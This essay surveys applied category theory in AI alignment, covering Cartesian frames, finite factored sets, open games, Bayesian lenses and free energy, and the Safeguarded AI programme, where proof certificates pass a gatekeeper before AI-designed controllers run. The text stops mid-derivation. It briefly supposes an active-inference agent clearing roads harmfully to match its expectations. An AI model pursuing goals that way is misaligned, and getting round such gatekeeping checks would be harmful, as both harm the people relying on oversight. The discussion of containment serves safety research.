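# Is applied category theory a productive mathematical language for alignment and agent foundations?

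## What is applied category theory, and what is claimed for it in AI safety?

Applied category theory is the use of category theory to describe systems, processes and models outside pure mathematics. Mathematicians developed category theory in the 1940s as a common language for comparing structures in algebra with those in topology. *What is Applied Category Theory?* (Bradley, 2018) lists chemistry, neuroscience, natural language processing, causality and databases among the fields that have since adopted it. Researchers who use it in these fields mostly want an exact account of how small systems make up a large one, and a reliable way to translate one kind of model into another. Since at least 2021, several mathematicians have argued that AI safety needs both.

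AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems do what people want, including systems more capable than the people who supervise them. Much of the work is engineering. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda for AI safety, divides the development of trustworthy systems into specifying what a system is for, building it, and verifying that it works as specified. Agent foundations seeks precise mathematical accounts of agency, goals and decision, on the view that people must define a property before they can specify or verify it.

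Some researchers in this area think they lack concepts more than proofs or computing power. *Convergence of abstractions*, a page in an agent foundations wiki, gives an example. Any AI system will have a model of the world made up of abstractions such as "cat" or "pain". It is unclear how abstractions form, how much freedom anyone has in choosing them, or when a difference between two people's abstractions means that one of them is mistaken. A designer who wants an AI system to share human concepts would need to answer all three questions.

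### Categories and functors

A category consists of objects, arrows between them, and a rule for composing arrows end to end. If f is an arrow from X to Y and g is an arrow from Y to Z, the rule gives an arrow g∘f from X to Z, read "f, then g". Composition follows two laws: every object has an identity arrow, which changes nothing when composed with another arrow, and grouping does not matter, so h∘(g∘f) = (h∘g)∘f. Fong and Spivak (2018) explain the second law in their introductory textbook, *Seven Sketches in Compositionality*, by saying that combining a chain of chains gives the same result as combining the one long chain.

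Finite sets form a category in which the arrows are functions. They also form a second category, more useful for modelling uncertainty, in which the arrows are channels. A channel from X to Y is a rule that gives, for each input x, a probability distribution over the outputs y, written f(y | x). To compose two channels, one sums over everything that might have happened in the middle:

(g∘f)(z | x) = Σ_y g(z | y) · f(y | x)

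The identity channel returns its input with probability 1.

A functor F is a translation from one category to another that preserves composition. It sends each object X to an object F(X) and each arrow f from X to Y to an arrow F(f) from F(X) to F(Y). It sends identities to identities, and it satisfies

F(g∘f) = F(g)∘F(f)

The simplest case here turns functions into channels. It leaves every set unchanged and sends a function f to the channel that, given x, outputs f(x) with probability 1. Composing the channels for f and g leaves only the term with y = f(x) in the sum, so the result outputs g(f(x)) with probability 1. Composing the functions first gives the same channel, so the equation holds.

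In applications, the equation is a condition on a method of analysis. Assembling a system and then analysing it (the left side) must give the same result as analysing each part and then combining the results (the right side). If this always holds, the analysis is compositional, and the behaviour of the whole follows from the behaviour of the parts and the way they fit together.

Many sensible-looking analyses fail this requirement. Suppose the camera software in a car labels a shape on the road "bag" with probability 0.4, "dog" with probability 0.3 and "child" with probability 0.3. The controller drives on for a bag and brakes for a dog or a child. If we summarise each component by its most likely output, the label is "bag" and we predict that the car drives on, but the car actually brakes with probability 0.6. "Most likely output" is therefore not a functor, and an engineer who used it to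 certify the two components would mispredict what the car does. Keeping the whole distribution at each stage fixes the error.

In most applied work, the functor maps a category of diagrams to a category of behaviours. Bradley calls these syntax and semantics, as with grammar and the meanings of words, or diagrams of chemical reactions and the differential equations that govern those reactions. *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) applies this to AI by treating an agent architecture as a wiring diagram and each concrete agent as a functor out of it.

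### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

Fong and Spivak open their book with an example in which a system is a way of linking three points, A, B and C. Links run in both directions, and if A is linked to B and B to C, then A is linked to C. There are five such systems: one with no links, three with a single linked pair, and one with all three points linked. The points might be sites on a power grid, or people who can infect one another.

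An observer, Alice, observes only whether A is linked to C. Her observation, Φ, is true for two of the five systems and false for the other three. Let system S link only A and B, and let system T link only B and C. Then Φ(S) and Φ(T) are both false. Joining the systems, written S ∨ T, means pooling their links and adding any links that follow by chaining. The joined system links A to C, so Φ(S ∨ T) is true.

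If A is an infected person and C a vulnerable one, two local authorities can each truthfully report that they find no route from A to C in their own records, even though one exists. Similarly, two programs that leak nothing on their own can together leak confidential files if one copies the files to a shared folder and the other publishes whatever it finds there.

Fong and Spivak call such surprises generative effects and capture them in an inequality, with "false" counting as less than "true" and ∨ between truth values meaning "or":

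Φ(S) ∨ Φ(T) ≤ Φ(S ∨ T)

A dangerous link in either part is also in the whole, so finding one shows that the whole is unsafe, but finding none doesn't show that it is safe. Inspectors can rely on checking the parts separately and combining their verdicts only when the two sides of the inequality are always equal. When the sides can differ, inspecting each part more carefully for the same links doesn't help. Alice needs a more detailed observation that also records what happens at B.

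In the three-point case this saves nothing, because recording all the links among A, B and C means recording the entire system. It can save more in larger systems. Suppose a regional grid has a thousand sites but connects to its neighbours at only four terminals, and the question concerns only those terminals. Then an analyst only needs to record which of the four the region links together, and there are just 15 ways to group four points. The other 996 sites can be left out. How much detail an analyst can safely omit depends on how the parts connect, and a good compositional theory makes that precise.

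Someone still has to choose Φ, which here means deciding that a link from A to C is the danger. Someone also has to identify every link. If S and T are also connected by a cable that nobody recorded, the calculation will be wrong about the grid even though it is correct for the model. There is also no guarantee that a short enough summary exists. This example doesn't need category theory, since any engineer who can trace a path through a network will see the problem, so the case for the general theory has to rest on systems where the right summary is hard to guess.

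### The Topos Institute's case and the 2021 summit

The main institutional advocate of the approach is the Topos Institute, a research non-profit in Berkeley that now has a British branch. Its plan for 2025–2028, the *Topos Strategic Plan*, is to develop a new mathematical science of systems, covering communication, cooperation and collective sense-making, and then apply it in open-source software. AI safety is one of several applications.

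Topos Institute's *Finding the Right Abstractions* (2021), the page for a summit of that name, describes a "hammer and nail situation" in which category theorists have tools for making and layering abstractions, and many people in AI safety feel they lack good abstractions for intelligence, agency and optimization. In *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary*, Hirsh, a category theorist, argues that agency, intelligence, flourishing and control are at the core of AI safety, and that mathematicians have not yet abstracted any of them well. Hirsh thought category theory "particularly well suited" to the job because it has a record of giving insight into structures that numbers and other simple measures describe badly, and because it focuses on a thing's context more than its content.

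The summit grew out of exchanges between Topos and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which does foundational work on the safety of smarter-than-human AI. David Spivak of Topos organised it with Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant, two AI safety researchers, and the Long-Term Future Fund gave $50,000. The participants met online for three hours on each of six days in May 2021 and heard fourteen talks. The AI safety researchers came from MIRI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Future of Humanity Institute and a company that automates contract negotiations. The category theorists came from Topos, Stanford, Oxford, Johns Hopkins and the University of California, Riverside.

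Hirsh lists what each group wanted to know, and the two lists hardly match. The safety researchers asked how to control the existential risk from AI, how people could keep as much control over their environment as they have now, and how to prove causal relationships from statistical data alone. The category theorists asked what control is, what a problem is, what a thing is, and what makes something alive.

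Spivak's talk *Cultivating Strategies* (2021) shows the appeal and the drawback of the second kind of question. In the slides, Spivak describes a good abstraction as one with little content and a lot of structure. Utility functions, the usual way to represent what an agent wants, fare badly by that standard. A utility function assigns numbers to a space of possibilities, and Spivak wanted to know first what that space is and where it comes from. He preferred to begin with open dynamical systems, which have hidden internal states and interact through an interface. His complaint about utility functions is fair, but his replacement was incomplete. He acknowledges in the slides that he had no mathematical account of what moves an agent to learn or to act, which a utility function is at least supposed to provide.

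Hirsh judged the summit very successful at bringing the two communities together. But he reported that safety researchers repeatedly proposed approaches to problems, only for someone, often a category theorist, to question the concepts behind them. For example, when one person said that we want to control AI, another asked whether a thermostat controls the temperature of a room or the temperature controls the thermostat. Hirsh sympathised with the questioners, but in most of the conversations he witnessed, he heard no explicit attempt by the category theorists to move from questioning the concepts to offering tools.

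Hirsh used Russell's paradox to suggest what such a tool might look like. The paradox showed that not every description can define a set, and mathematicians escaped it by adding rules for building new sets out of old ones. Perhaps "control" and "intelligence" also need structure, rather than an assumption that they make sense everywhere. Hirsh's best example from the summit was Garrabrant's theory of finite factored sets, which makes the division of the world into variables part of the mathematics instead of taking a list of variables as given. The theory can then be used to prove some causal claims from data. This is a substantial result, but it came from the AI safety researchers at the summit. Hirsh proposed a second summit, "Testing the Right Abstractions", to find out whether any of the ideas were suitable.

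Most people who apply category theory to AI safety work on Safeguarded AI, a £59 million British programme to build software for specifying what an AI-designed system must do and checking that it does it. The mathematician John Baez said this in March 2026, after the pseudonymous Moby-Dick (2026), in *AI Alignment from a Category-Theoretic Point of View*, asked a category theory forum who was working on alignment. Another member replied that agent foundations also increasingly draws on these tools. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's current thesis, Ammann calls its "categorical and diagrammatic foundations" a bet. Critics, many of them on the forum LessWrong, think the mathematics mostly restates what people already knew. Baez, whose own work the programme uses, has stayed out of it, and in *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025) he professes "profoundly mixed emotions".

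### What "productive" could mean

Valeria de Paiva, a speaker at the summit, asked in her abstract how anyone knows that an abstraction is right. People who disagree about applied category theory often have different answers in mind, and at least four are worth distinguishing.

A language might be productive because it leads to theorems that nobody had found otherwise. Restating a known result in categorical terms would not qualify. Category theorists take this concern seriously too. Pierre R (2025), in *Papers Where CT Is Essential For Theoretical Results in AI?*, raised the question on their forum after a professor of category theory asked something about a thesis proposal that the student could not answer. "Essential" is a harsh standard, because a theorem found with categories may later turn out to have an elementary proof. A fairer test is whether the result was new and whether category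 theory made it easier to find.

Applied category theory could also produce an algorithm or tool that people use. Topos demonstrated its modelling software, CatColab, to the Safeguarded AI teams in Bristol in August 2025. A demonstration shows that the software exists and that its makers can operate it, but it is weak evidence that other people use it. Use by people who have no stake in category theory and could have chosen another tool would be much better evidence.

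A concept can also be productive if other researchers adopt it and use it to state their own problems. Bradley quotes a 2016 paper on circuit diagrams in which Baez and Brendan Fong did not expect their formalism to help practitioners immediately. They expected ideas to flow at first from the applied fields to the mathematicians, who hoped to help those fields in the long run. After ten years, it is reasonable to start checking whether they have.

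The most demanding product is a safety result about a system that people run or could run. It would be a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that states its assumptions about the system's surroundings. Ammann describes a scale that runs from toy examples and isolated lemmas, through verified components, to whole systems that withstand real-world change and attack. The three linked points are at the very bottom of this scale.

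## What has category theory added to the theory of agency?

A theory of agency has to describe what an agent can do, what it wants and what it believes. Researchers have built a categorical construction for each: Cartesian frames for options, open games for goals, and Bayesian lenses for beliefs. All three rely on pairs of maps that run in opposite directions, because an agent affects its surroundings and is affected by them.

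### Cartesian frames

Most models of an agent fix its inputs and outputs, so the modeller has to decide where the agent ends and the environment begins before doing any mathematics. Scott Garrabrant of MIRI wanted to make that boundary adjustable. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, the first of twelve posts, he starts from the set of all possible worlds and treats each division into agent and environment as one "frame" among many.

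Let W be a set of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame over W is a triple (A, E, ·), where A is the set of choices open to the agent, E is the set of states the environment might be in, and · is a function from A × E to W. If the agent chooses a and the environment is in state e, the resulting world is a·e. A finite frame is therefore a table with a row for each choice and a column for each state. Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, a set of slides, uses the example of someone who may or may not carry an umbrella:

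| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | ur | us |
| No umbrella | nr | ns |

A property of the world is a set S of worlds. For instance, "the agent has an umbrella" is {ur, us}. The agent can ensure S if some row lies entirely inside S, and can prevent S if some row lies entirely outside it. S is controllable if the agent can do both. Having an umbrella is controllable here, but staying dry, {ur, us, ns}, is not. The agent can ensure that it stays dry by carrying the umbrella, but can't prevent it, because on a sunny day the agent stays dry with or without one.

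S is observable if the agent can make its behaviour depend on S. More exactly, for any two choices a₀ and a₁, some choice a must give the same world as a₀ whenever the result is in S, and the same world as a₁ whenever the result is outside S. In the table above, only the trivial properties (always true and always false) are observable. To model an agent who checks the weather first, Garrabrant adds two rows, "umbrella only if it rains" and "umbrella only if it is sunny". Rain then becomes observable, and the agent gains control over whether the umbrella matches the weather.

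Garrabrant's first theorem is that no property is both controllable and observable, provided E is not empty. If S is observable, every column lies entirely inside S or entirely outside it. To see why, suppose some column e contains a world outside S, which the agent gets by choosing a₀, and a world inside S, which it gets by choosing a₁. Since S is observable, there is a choice a that copies a₀ when the result is in S and a₁ when it is not. If a·e is in S, it equals a₀·e, which is outside S. If a·e is outside S, it equals a₁·e, which is inside S. Both cases are impossible, so no such column exists. But if S were also controllable, one row would lie entirely inside S and another entirely outside it, so every column would contain a world of each kind. Since E is not empty, there is at least one column, and S cannot be both controllable and observable.

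The theorem depends on Garrabrant's narrow definition of "observable", which covers only what an agent can condition its choice on. It sounds false in everyday terms because people can see whether they are carrying an umbrella, which they also control. But an agent that could condition on a property it controlled could resolve to make the property false whenever it was true, which is a contradiction. Oddly, the definitions also imply that an agent able to pick any world it likes observes nothing of interest, while a powerless bystander observes everything. If Garrabrant adds a column in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born, the agent no longer controls anything, because no choice can rule the meteor in or out. He then has to ask what the agent controls assuming there is no meteor.

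None of this needs category theory. The definitions use sets and functions, and the proof works by checking one column of a table. Mathematicians had already studied the frames as Chu spaces, and Garrabrant renamed them because he was interpreting them as agents.

Category theory comes in with the arrows. A morphism from (A, E, ·) to (B, F, ⋆) is a pair of functions, g from A to B and h from F back to E, such that

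a·h(f) = g(a)⋆f

for every a in A and f in F. Roughly, a morphism exists when the second agent is at least as strong as the first. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, a version of the theory for philosophers, give the example of a driver who values the seaside road at 1, 5 or 7 in rain, cloud or sun, and the highway at 5 in any weather. She then discovers a country road worth 6 in any weather. A morphism runs from her old table to her new one. None runs back, because 6 appears nowhere in the old table.

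Morphisms are most useful for describing agents inside other agents. Let ⊥ be the frame whose agent picks a world. Garrabrant and colleagues call C a subagent of D if every morphism from C to ⊥ can be written as a morphism from C to D followed by one from D to ⊥. This definition covers a member of a team, for whom the other members' choices are part of the environment, and the driver after she has committed to avoiding the country road. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every subagent arises from a combination of these two cases, in which the larger agent commits to some of its options and then hands part of the remaining choice over to the environment. The categorical definition also almost immediately implies that a subagent of a subagent of D is itself a subagent of D.

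Garrabrant does something similar in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, where he redefines control as the existence of a certain morphism and shows that this agrees with the row test. It follows directly that a stronger agent controls whatever a weaker one does. So category theory shortened some proofs and gave a single definition for cases that look different, but the main theorem would hold without it. Garrabrant didn't claim more than this, and in *Category-theory-first approaches*, a comment on the final post, he describes himself as "not especially proficient in category theory" and suggests that someone more proficient could make the framework much better by rewriting it.

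Others have made limited use of the theory. In the discussion printed with *Finite Factored Sets*, the transcript of a talk by Garrabrant, Ramana Kumar says he formalised the results on Cartesian frames in HOL, a program for checking proofs. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) adopts Cartesian frames as its model of agents, because they separate the agent from the environment while keeping the agent part of the world. The concept has spread, then, though borrowing a definition is a modest use of a theory. Frames also leave a lot out. They describe options, and in 2021 Garrabrant and his co-authors still listed adding probabilities as future work. Without probabilities, nobody can state within the framework that an agent maximises expected utility.

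### Why Garrabrant moved on to factored sets

Garrabrant wanted the theory to explain time, but time is awkward to represent with frames. Suppose Yosef picks a binary digit, Zoe picks the next, and Yosef picks the third. Yosef can use Zoe's digit when choosing his last digit but not when choosing his first, so her digit isn't observable in the frame for the whole game. It becomes observable once Garrabrant moves Yosef's first choice into the environment. He proves that as an agent moves through time this way, what it controls can only shrink and what it observes can only grow, but he has to supply the sequence of times himself.

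In the AXRP podcast interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, Garrabrant gives a deeper reason for his dissatisfaction. A frame uses the product A × E, which assumes that the agent's choice and the environment's state can vary independently. He wanted to derive that independence from something more basic.

That led him to finite factored sets, the theory that Hirsh picked out from the 2021 summit. A finite factored set is a finite set together with several ways of dividing it into parts. These divisions, called factors, are chosen so that picking one part from each leaves exactly one element, just as picking a row and a column of a grid leaves one cell. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. Two variables are orthogonal if their histories don't overlap, and one comes before another if its history is strictly contained in the other's. In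 *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021), Garrabrant proves that two variables are orthogonal exactly when they are independent under every probability distribution that treats the factors as independent. A version of this holds when a third variable is known.

His best example comes from a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A symbol is 0 or 1, and blue or green. Call it "grue" if it is a green 0 or a blue 1. Number and grueness describe the symbol as fully as number and colour do, so it is hard to explain why colour seems more natural. Suppose the data show that number and colour are independent. Colour and grueness together determine the number, so every factor in the number's history is in the history of colour or of grueness. Because number and colour are independent, their histories share no factors, so all of the number's factors must be in grueness's history. The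 same argument works for colour, so grueness depends on everything that number and colour depend on, and comes after both. This is relevant to how an AI system might form concepts.

The method fails if all four symbols are equally likely. Number, colour and grueness are then pairwise independent, and the data don't favour any two of them over the third. Garrabrant acknowledged that his theory had no reasonable way to handle this distribution. In 2021 he also didn't know whether a computer could always decide which conclusions about time follow from a given set of independence facts.

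In *Factored Space Models*, Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) developed the idea into an alternative to causal graphs, the standard diagrams of what causes what. When some variables are exact functions of others, as the temperature of a gas is of the energies of its particles, in general no causal graph containing both gets all the independence facts right. The paper proves a theorem about independence that covers such variables, and the standard theorem about reading independence off a causal graph is a special case of it.

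That is a new theorem and a useful one for agent foundations, but its definitions use products, functions and intersections of sets, with hardly any category theory. Category theory mostly helped Garrabrant decide what to look for. A factored set with two factors is in effect a Cartesian frame that doesn't specify which factor is the agent. Garrabrant also told AXRP that the categorical definition of a subagent carries over, with "every morphism passes through D" becoming "once you know what D does, learning about C tells you nothing more about the world". He has since moved partway back towards frames, writing in *Boundaries vs Frames* that people may need to reason with several frames that have no common underlying factorisation.

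### Open games

Cartesian frames do not represent goals. Game theory does, but game theorists usually write out a whole game at once, as a table of payoffs or a tree of moves. *Compositional Game Theory* (Ghani, Hedges and colleagues, 2018) builds games from pieces that can be analysed separately and then joined.

The pieces connect through lenses. A lens from (X, S) to (Y, R) consists of a forward map f from X to Y and a backward map f♯ from X × R to S. In a game, X is what a player sees, Y is the player's move, R is the payoff that comes back, and S is whatever passes back to earlier players. To chain this lens to another, (g, g♯), one runs the forward maps in order and the backward maps in reverse:

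x ↦ g(f(x))  and  (x, q) ↦ f♯(x, g♯(f(x), q))

A morphism of Cartesian frames has a similar shape, except that its backward map doesn't depend on x.

An open game has a set of strategies, a lens for each strategy, and a rule for which strategies are best responses. The rule depends on a context, which is what has happened so far and a function k that gives the payoff of each possible move. When two games run in sequence, the analyst finds k for the earlier game by running the later one on every move the earlier player might make. The later game starts from the move the earlier player actually makes. When two games run in parallel, the analyst judges each with the other's strategy held fixed. A combination of strategies, one for each game, is an equilibrium if each strategy is a best response in the context the others create.

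Suppose a firm decides whether to enter a market, and the company already there, the incumbent, then decides whether to start a price war. If the firm stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters, each gets 1 if the incumbent accommodates and −1 if there is a price war. Now suppose the firm's strategy is to stay out, and the incumbent's is to start a price war if the firm enters. Against that strategy, the firm would get −1 by entering and 0 by staying out, so it should stay out. The incumbent then never has to act on its threat, so every strategy it has is a best response, and the pair of strategies counts as an equilibrium.

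This is a Nash equilibrium, but many game theorists would object that the threat isn't credible, because once a rival enters, the incumbent would do better to accommodate it. To exclude the threat, an analyst needs a stricter best-response rule that tests the incumbent's reply to every possible move. The composition works correctly under either rule, but the analyst has to choose one.

Knowing the equilibria of each piece of a game isn't enough to work out the equilibria of the whole, because a player's best move depends on what the others will do. The pieces' best-response rules do contain enough information, and Ghani, Hedges and colleagues prove that these rules combine consistently however the analyst groups the pieces. This is a good example of researchers working out how much detail a compositional theory has to keep. But the theory mostly recovers equilibria that game theorists already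 knew how to define, and checking a proposed strategy piece by piece doesn't make it easy to find an equilibrium.

The later programme, categorical cybernetics, extends the approach to other systems that steer something and receive feedback. *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics* (Capucci, Gavranović, Hedges and colleagues, 2021) uses the same terms to describe players choosing strategies and learning algorithms adjusting weights. *Value Iteration is Optic Composition* (Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto, 2022) shows that a standard planning algorithm, which works backwards from rewards to find the value of each situation, amounts to composing generalised lenses. The paper's contribution is a new description of the algorithm, which dates from the 1950s.

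Hedges and others also wrote a Haskell program, the Open Game Engine. The user supplies a game and a set of strategies, and the program checks whether any player would gain by deviating. 20squares, a consultancy, has used it to analyse the incentives in blockchain protocols. This is a practical use outside mathematics, but not quite an independent one, because Philipp Zahn, a co-founder of 20squares, also co-wrote *Compositional Game Theory*. Hedges and Neil Ghani, who also co-wrote that paper, have turned to AI verification. *Category Theorists in AI* (Baez, 2025) lists both at Glaive, a non-profit in Glasgow that designs programming languages based on category theory with funding from the Safeguarded AI programme.

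Open games are difficult to apply to alignment mainly because they need the players' payoffs as an input. A modeller can work these out reasonably well from a blockchain protocol, but often doesn't know what an advanced AI system is trying to achieve.

### Bayesian lenses

Toby St Clere Smithe, a mathematician, uses the same two-way structure for belief. He works at VERSES, an AI company whose chief scientist, Karl Friston, developed active inference. In a Bayesian lens, the forward map is a channel f from causes x to observations y. The backward map takes a prior π over the causes and an observation, and returns an updated distribution over the causes. If the update is exact, it follows Bayes' rule:

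f†_π(x | y) = f(y | x) π(x) / p(y),  where p(y) = Σ_x f(y | x) π(x)

Now add a second channel g from Y to Z. The central result is that the inverse of the composite channel is the composite of the inverses, each taken at the right prior:

(g∘f)†_π = f†_π ∘ g†_p

The right prior for f is π, and the right prior for g is p, the distribution over Y that π and f determine. For finite sets, the proof starts by multiplying the two inverses, which gives f(y | x)π(x)/p(y) times g(z | y)p(y)/p(z). The p(y) terms cancel, and summing over y leaves Bayes' rule for the whole chain. The result applies only to observations with positive probability.

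Suppose X = 1 means that a patient has a disease, Y = 1 that a sample contains a marker, and Z = 1 that a test comes back positive. Let P(X=1) = 0.2. The marker is present with probability 0.9 in patients with the disease and 0.1 in those without it, and the test is positive with probability 0.8 if the marker is present and 0.2 if it isn't. A positive test then has probability 0.74 for a patient with the disease and 0.26 for one without. Updating directly gives

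P(X=1 | Z=1) = (0.2 × 0.74) / (0.2 × 0.74 + 0.8 × 0.26) = 0.148 / 0.356 ≈ 0.416

The two-step calculation starts with the predicted probability of the marker, which is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. A positive test raises this to 0.208/0.356 ≈ 0.584. The probability of disease is 0.692 if the marker is present and 0.027 if it is absent, and weighting these by 0.584 and 0.416 again gives a probability of disease of 0.416. If the laboratory had ignored the patient's history and started from a 50% chance of the marker, it would have reported 0.8. The doctor would then have arrived at 0.559, which is wrong even though both would have applied Bayes' rule correctly to their own component.

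Statisticians already used the same cancellation to work backwards through a chain of hidden states. *The Compositional Structure of Bayesian Inference* (Braithwaite, Hedges and Smithe, 2023) proves the rule from general properties of channels, so it applies well beyond finite tables.

### Free energy and Smithe's definition of an agent

Exact updating is often too expensive, so practical systems use an approximate distribution q over the causes. A statistical game is a Bayesian lens with a loss function attached, which scores how well the backward map does. One such loss is free energy:

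F(q) = Σ_x q(x) log [ q(x) / (π(x) f(y | x)) ]

This equals the relative entropy between q and the exact posterior, minus log p(y). The relative entropy measures how far apart the two distributions are, and it is the only term that depends on q, so free energy is lowest when q matches the exact posterior. For the whole chain from disease to test, the correct answer of 0.416 has a free energy of about 1.033, using natural logarithms. If a doctor ignored the test and stayed at 0.2, the free energy would be 1.138.

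Free energies don't simply add up along a chain. Even with exact inference at both steps, the free energy is 1.033 for the test step and averages 0.912 for the marker step. These sum to 1.945, but the free energy of the whole chain is 1.033. The sum is higher because it also counts the improbability of the marker's value. Relative entropies do add up, as long as the analyst keeps the marker in the calculation instead of discarding it after use. *Approximate Inference via Fibrations of Statistical Games* (Smithe, 2023) builds this requirement into a modified way of composing channels. The formalism adds more than new terminology here, because it identifies which measure of error an engineer can sum across components and what information must be kept to do so.

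Active inference extends free energy from perception to action, so an agent can reduce it either by revising its beliefs or by acting to make its observations fit its model better. In *Structured Active Inference* (2024), Smithe describes an agent's generative model, its model of how its observations arise, as a system with an interface. The agent is a controller for this model, so the outputs of each are the inputs of the other. The interface can change with circumstances, as when a program can call a service only after logging in. Smithe also allows goals written as logical conditions and agents that manage other agents. He hopes that policies with well-defined interfaces will be easier to verify.

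The theorems concern models that someone has already specified, so they don't establish that brains or other living things minimise free energy, which is a disputed empirical claim. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg et al., 2022) argues that proponents of active inference mistakenly treat a statistical boundary, which a modeller uses to separate groups of variables, as a real boundary between an organism and its world. The composition rule for Bayesian updates holds whether or not this criticism is right. Minimising free energy also doesn't make an agent safe. Active inference usually represents goals as expectations about what the agent will observe, so an agent that "expects" clear roads has a reason to clear them, even if doing so causes harm.

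Smithe's *Structured Active Inference* is an extended abstract with no implementation or experiment. Baez lists him and a colleague at VERSES as working on compositional tools for approximate inference. VERSES has tested active inference itself. *AXIOM* (Heins, Van de Maele, Tschantz and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that learned simple arcade-style games within 10,000 steps. The paper compares this agent with other learning systems, so the results are evidence about the agent's design, not about Smithe's composition laws. To test those laws, someone would have to build the same agent with and without them and compare the errors or the engineering time.

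## Can it supply a language for checkable world models and specifications?

Safeguarded AI is the largest attempt to use applied category theory in AI safety. It is a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds high-risk research. David "davidad" Dalrymple, a software engineer, launched it in 2024, and it runs until the end of 2027. He wanted people to be able to use a very capable AI system without having to trust it.

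Under his plan, engineers write a world model, a formal description of the environment in which an AI system will act, and a specification of the behaviours they will accept. For a power grid, they might require that a new controller raise the yearly chance of a blackout by no more than one in ten thousand, compared with doing nothing. An AI system then designs the controller and produces a proof certificate, which is evidence that the controller meets the specification in that world model. A small trusted program checks the certificate, and a "gatekeeper" lets the controller run only if the certificate passes. The AI can use any method to find the certificate, because the check doesn't depend on where the certificate came from.

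Dalrymple had in mind "the critical period in the middle", a phrase from an interview that Baez quotes, when AI systems would be too dangerous to connect to the internet but not too clever to contain. These systems would stay isolated and design narrower ones, each with a guarantee for one context of use.

### The bet on a common language

A proof about a power grid may have to cover switches that are open or closed, voltages that vary continuously, unpredictable weather and a neural network that controls the supply. Engineers have good modelling languages for each of these, but the languages differ. In the programme's thesis of May 2026, Ammann argues that building the tools around any one language would limit what anyone could verify. The programme instead aims for a single substrate in which engineers can define all these languages and combine models written in them. The substrate should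 also handle cases where nobody can justify a precise probability.

Ammann bets on category theory because circuits, Petri nets, program syntax trees and many other models are all diagrams in the categorical sense, meaning objects related under specific rules. Set theory can describe all of them too, so this reason is weak on its own. The better argument is that category theory also has a developed account of how diagrams fit together and what a translation between them must preserve.

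The most ambitious version of the thesis compares the project to the relational model of data, which Edgar Codd proposed in 1970. Codd represented data as tables that people could query without knowing how the machine stored them, and the database language SQL grew out of his work. Ammann wants a similar foundation for uncertain knowledge that people and machines assemble from parts, with AI agents as the heaviest users. The planned database could require a proof with each new entry, so that checking data and checking proofs become the same operation. The comparison sets a high standard, because programmers with no interest in Codd's theory use relational databases every day.

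ARIA SgAI Notebook (2026), the programme's public notebook, describes a language that already combines several kinds of behaviour. In a Petri net, tokens sit in places, and transitions consume tokens and produce new ones. The programme is investing in an extended version called a stochastic dynamic coloured Petri net. In a model of a food warehouse, for example, a token could represent a crate and carry its expiry date. A shipping transition would accept only crates with more than a year left. Freshness would decline continuously, and delivery vans would break down after random delays that depend on their age. Engineers can define and use such a net without category theory, which becomes useful only if they need to connect the net to other kinds of model or reuse proofs across them.

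### Systems, interfaces and maps

The programme's main framework for checkable world models and specifications is the double operadic theory of systems. In *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, Libkind and Myers (2025) leave the modeller to specify what counts as a system, what its interface is, how interfaces connect, and what counts as a map from one system to another. They show how to specify these for differential equations, Petri nets, Markov decision processes and other models.

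The main addition is maps between systems. A map can relate a detailed model to a simpler one, or pick out a trajectory by sending each tick of a clock to the system's state at that moment. Earlier categorical theories described well how to wire systems together, but several left maps out or allowed them only between systems with the same interface. Libkind and Myers use a double category, which has two kinds of arrow. Here one kind represents wiring, the other represents maps, and squares record when the two are compatible.

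Suppose an engineer has a map from a detailed model of a water tank in a plant to a simpler one. If the map is compatible with the plant's wiring, it extends to a map from the detailed plant to the simplified plant, so the engineer doesn't have to justify the simplification again for the whole plant. Libkind and Myers acknowledge that you can't always work out everything a composite system does from what its parts do. Often a theory yields only some of the composite system's behaviours.

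### What a pump and a tank must promise each other

Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, use this framework to combine safety proofs. Assume-guarantee reasoning goes back to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli in 1985. Each component has an assumption α about its inputs and a guarantee γ about its outputs. Let s be the component's state and i its input, let u give its next state and v its output, and let φ mean "this state is safe". The engineer has to prove two things:

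φ(s) and α(i) ⇒ φ(u(s, i))

φ(s) ⇒ γ(v(s))

A safe pump produces an acceptable output, and it stays safe if its input is acceptable. To connect the pump to a tank, the engineer checks that the pump's guarantee implies the tank's assumption. The method also works when two components form a loop and rely on each other. Each component's output depends only on its present state, so if both are safe now, each gives the other an acceptable input, and both are safe at the next step.

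Capucci and Myers noticed that these two implications have the same form as the functions u and v. A machine is a lens, with v as its forward map and u as its backward map. A machine with a safety proof is therefore also a lens, in a category where every set comes with a marked subset of acceptable elements. Composing these lenses composes both the machines and their proofs.

Engineers use Lyapunov functions for continuous processes, where "safe or unsafe" is often too crude. A Lyapunov function is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else, and falls as the system settles, much as a swinging pendulum loses energy to friction. Outside disturbances may make the function rise, but only by an amount that depends on their size.

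Let x be the error in a pump's flow and y the error in a tank's water level. An electrical disturbance, a, affects the pump, and the pump's error affects the tank.

| | Pump | Tank |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | dx/dt = −x + a | dy/dt = −y + x/2 |
| Lyapunov function | x² | y² |
| Most that the input can add to its rate of change | a² | x²/4 |
| Guaranteed limit on the squared output | x² | y² |

For the pump, x² changes at the rate 2x(−x + a). Since 2xa is never more than x² + a², this rate is at most a² − x². The same calculation for the tank gives at most x²/4 − y². Adding the two gives a bound for the whole plant:

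d(x² + y²)/dt ≤ a² − ¾x² − y² ≤ a² − ¾(x² + y²)

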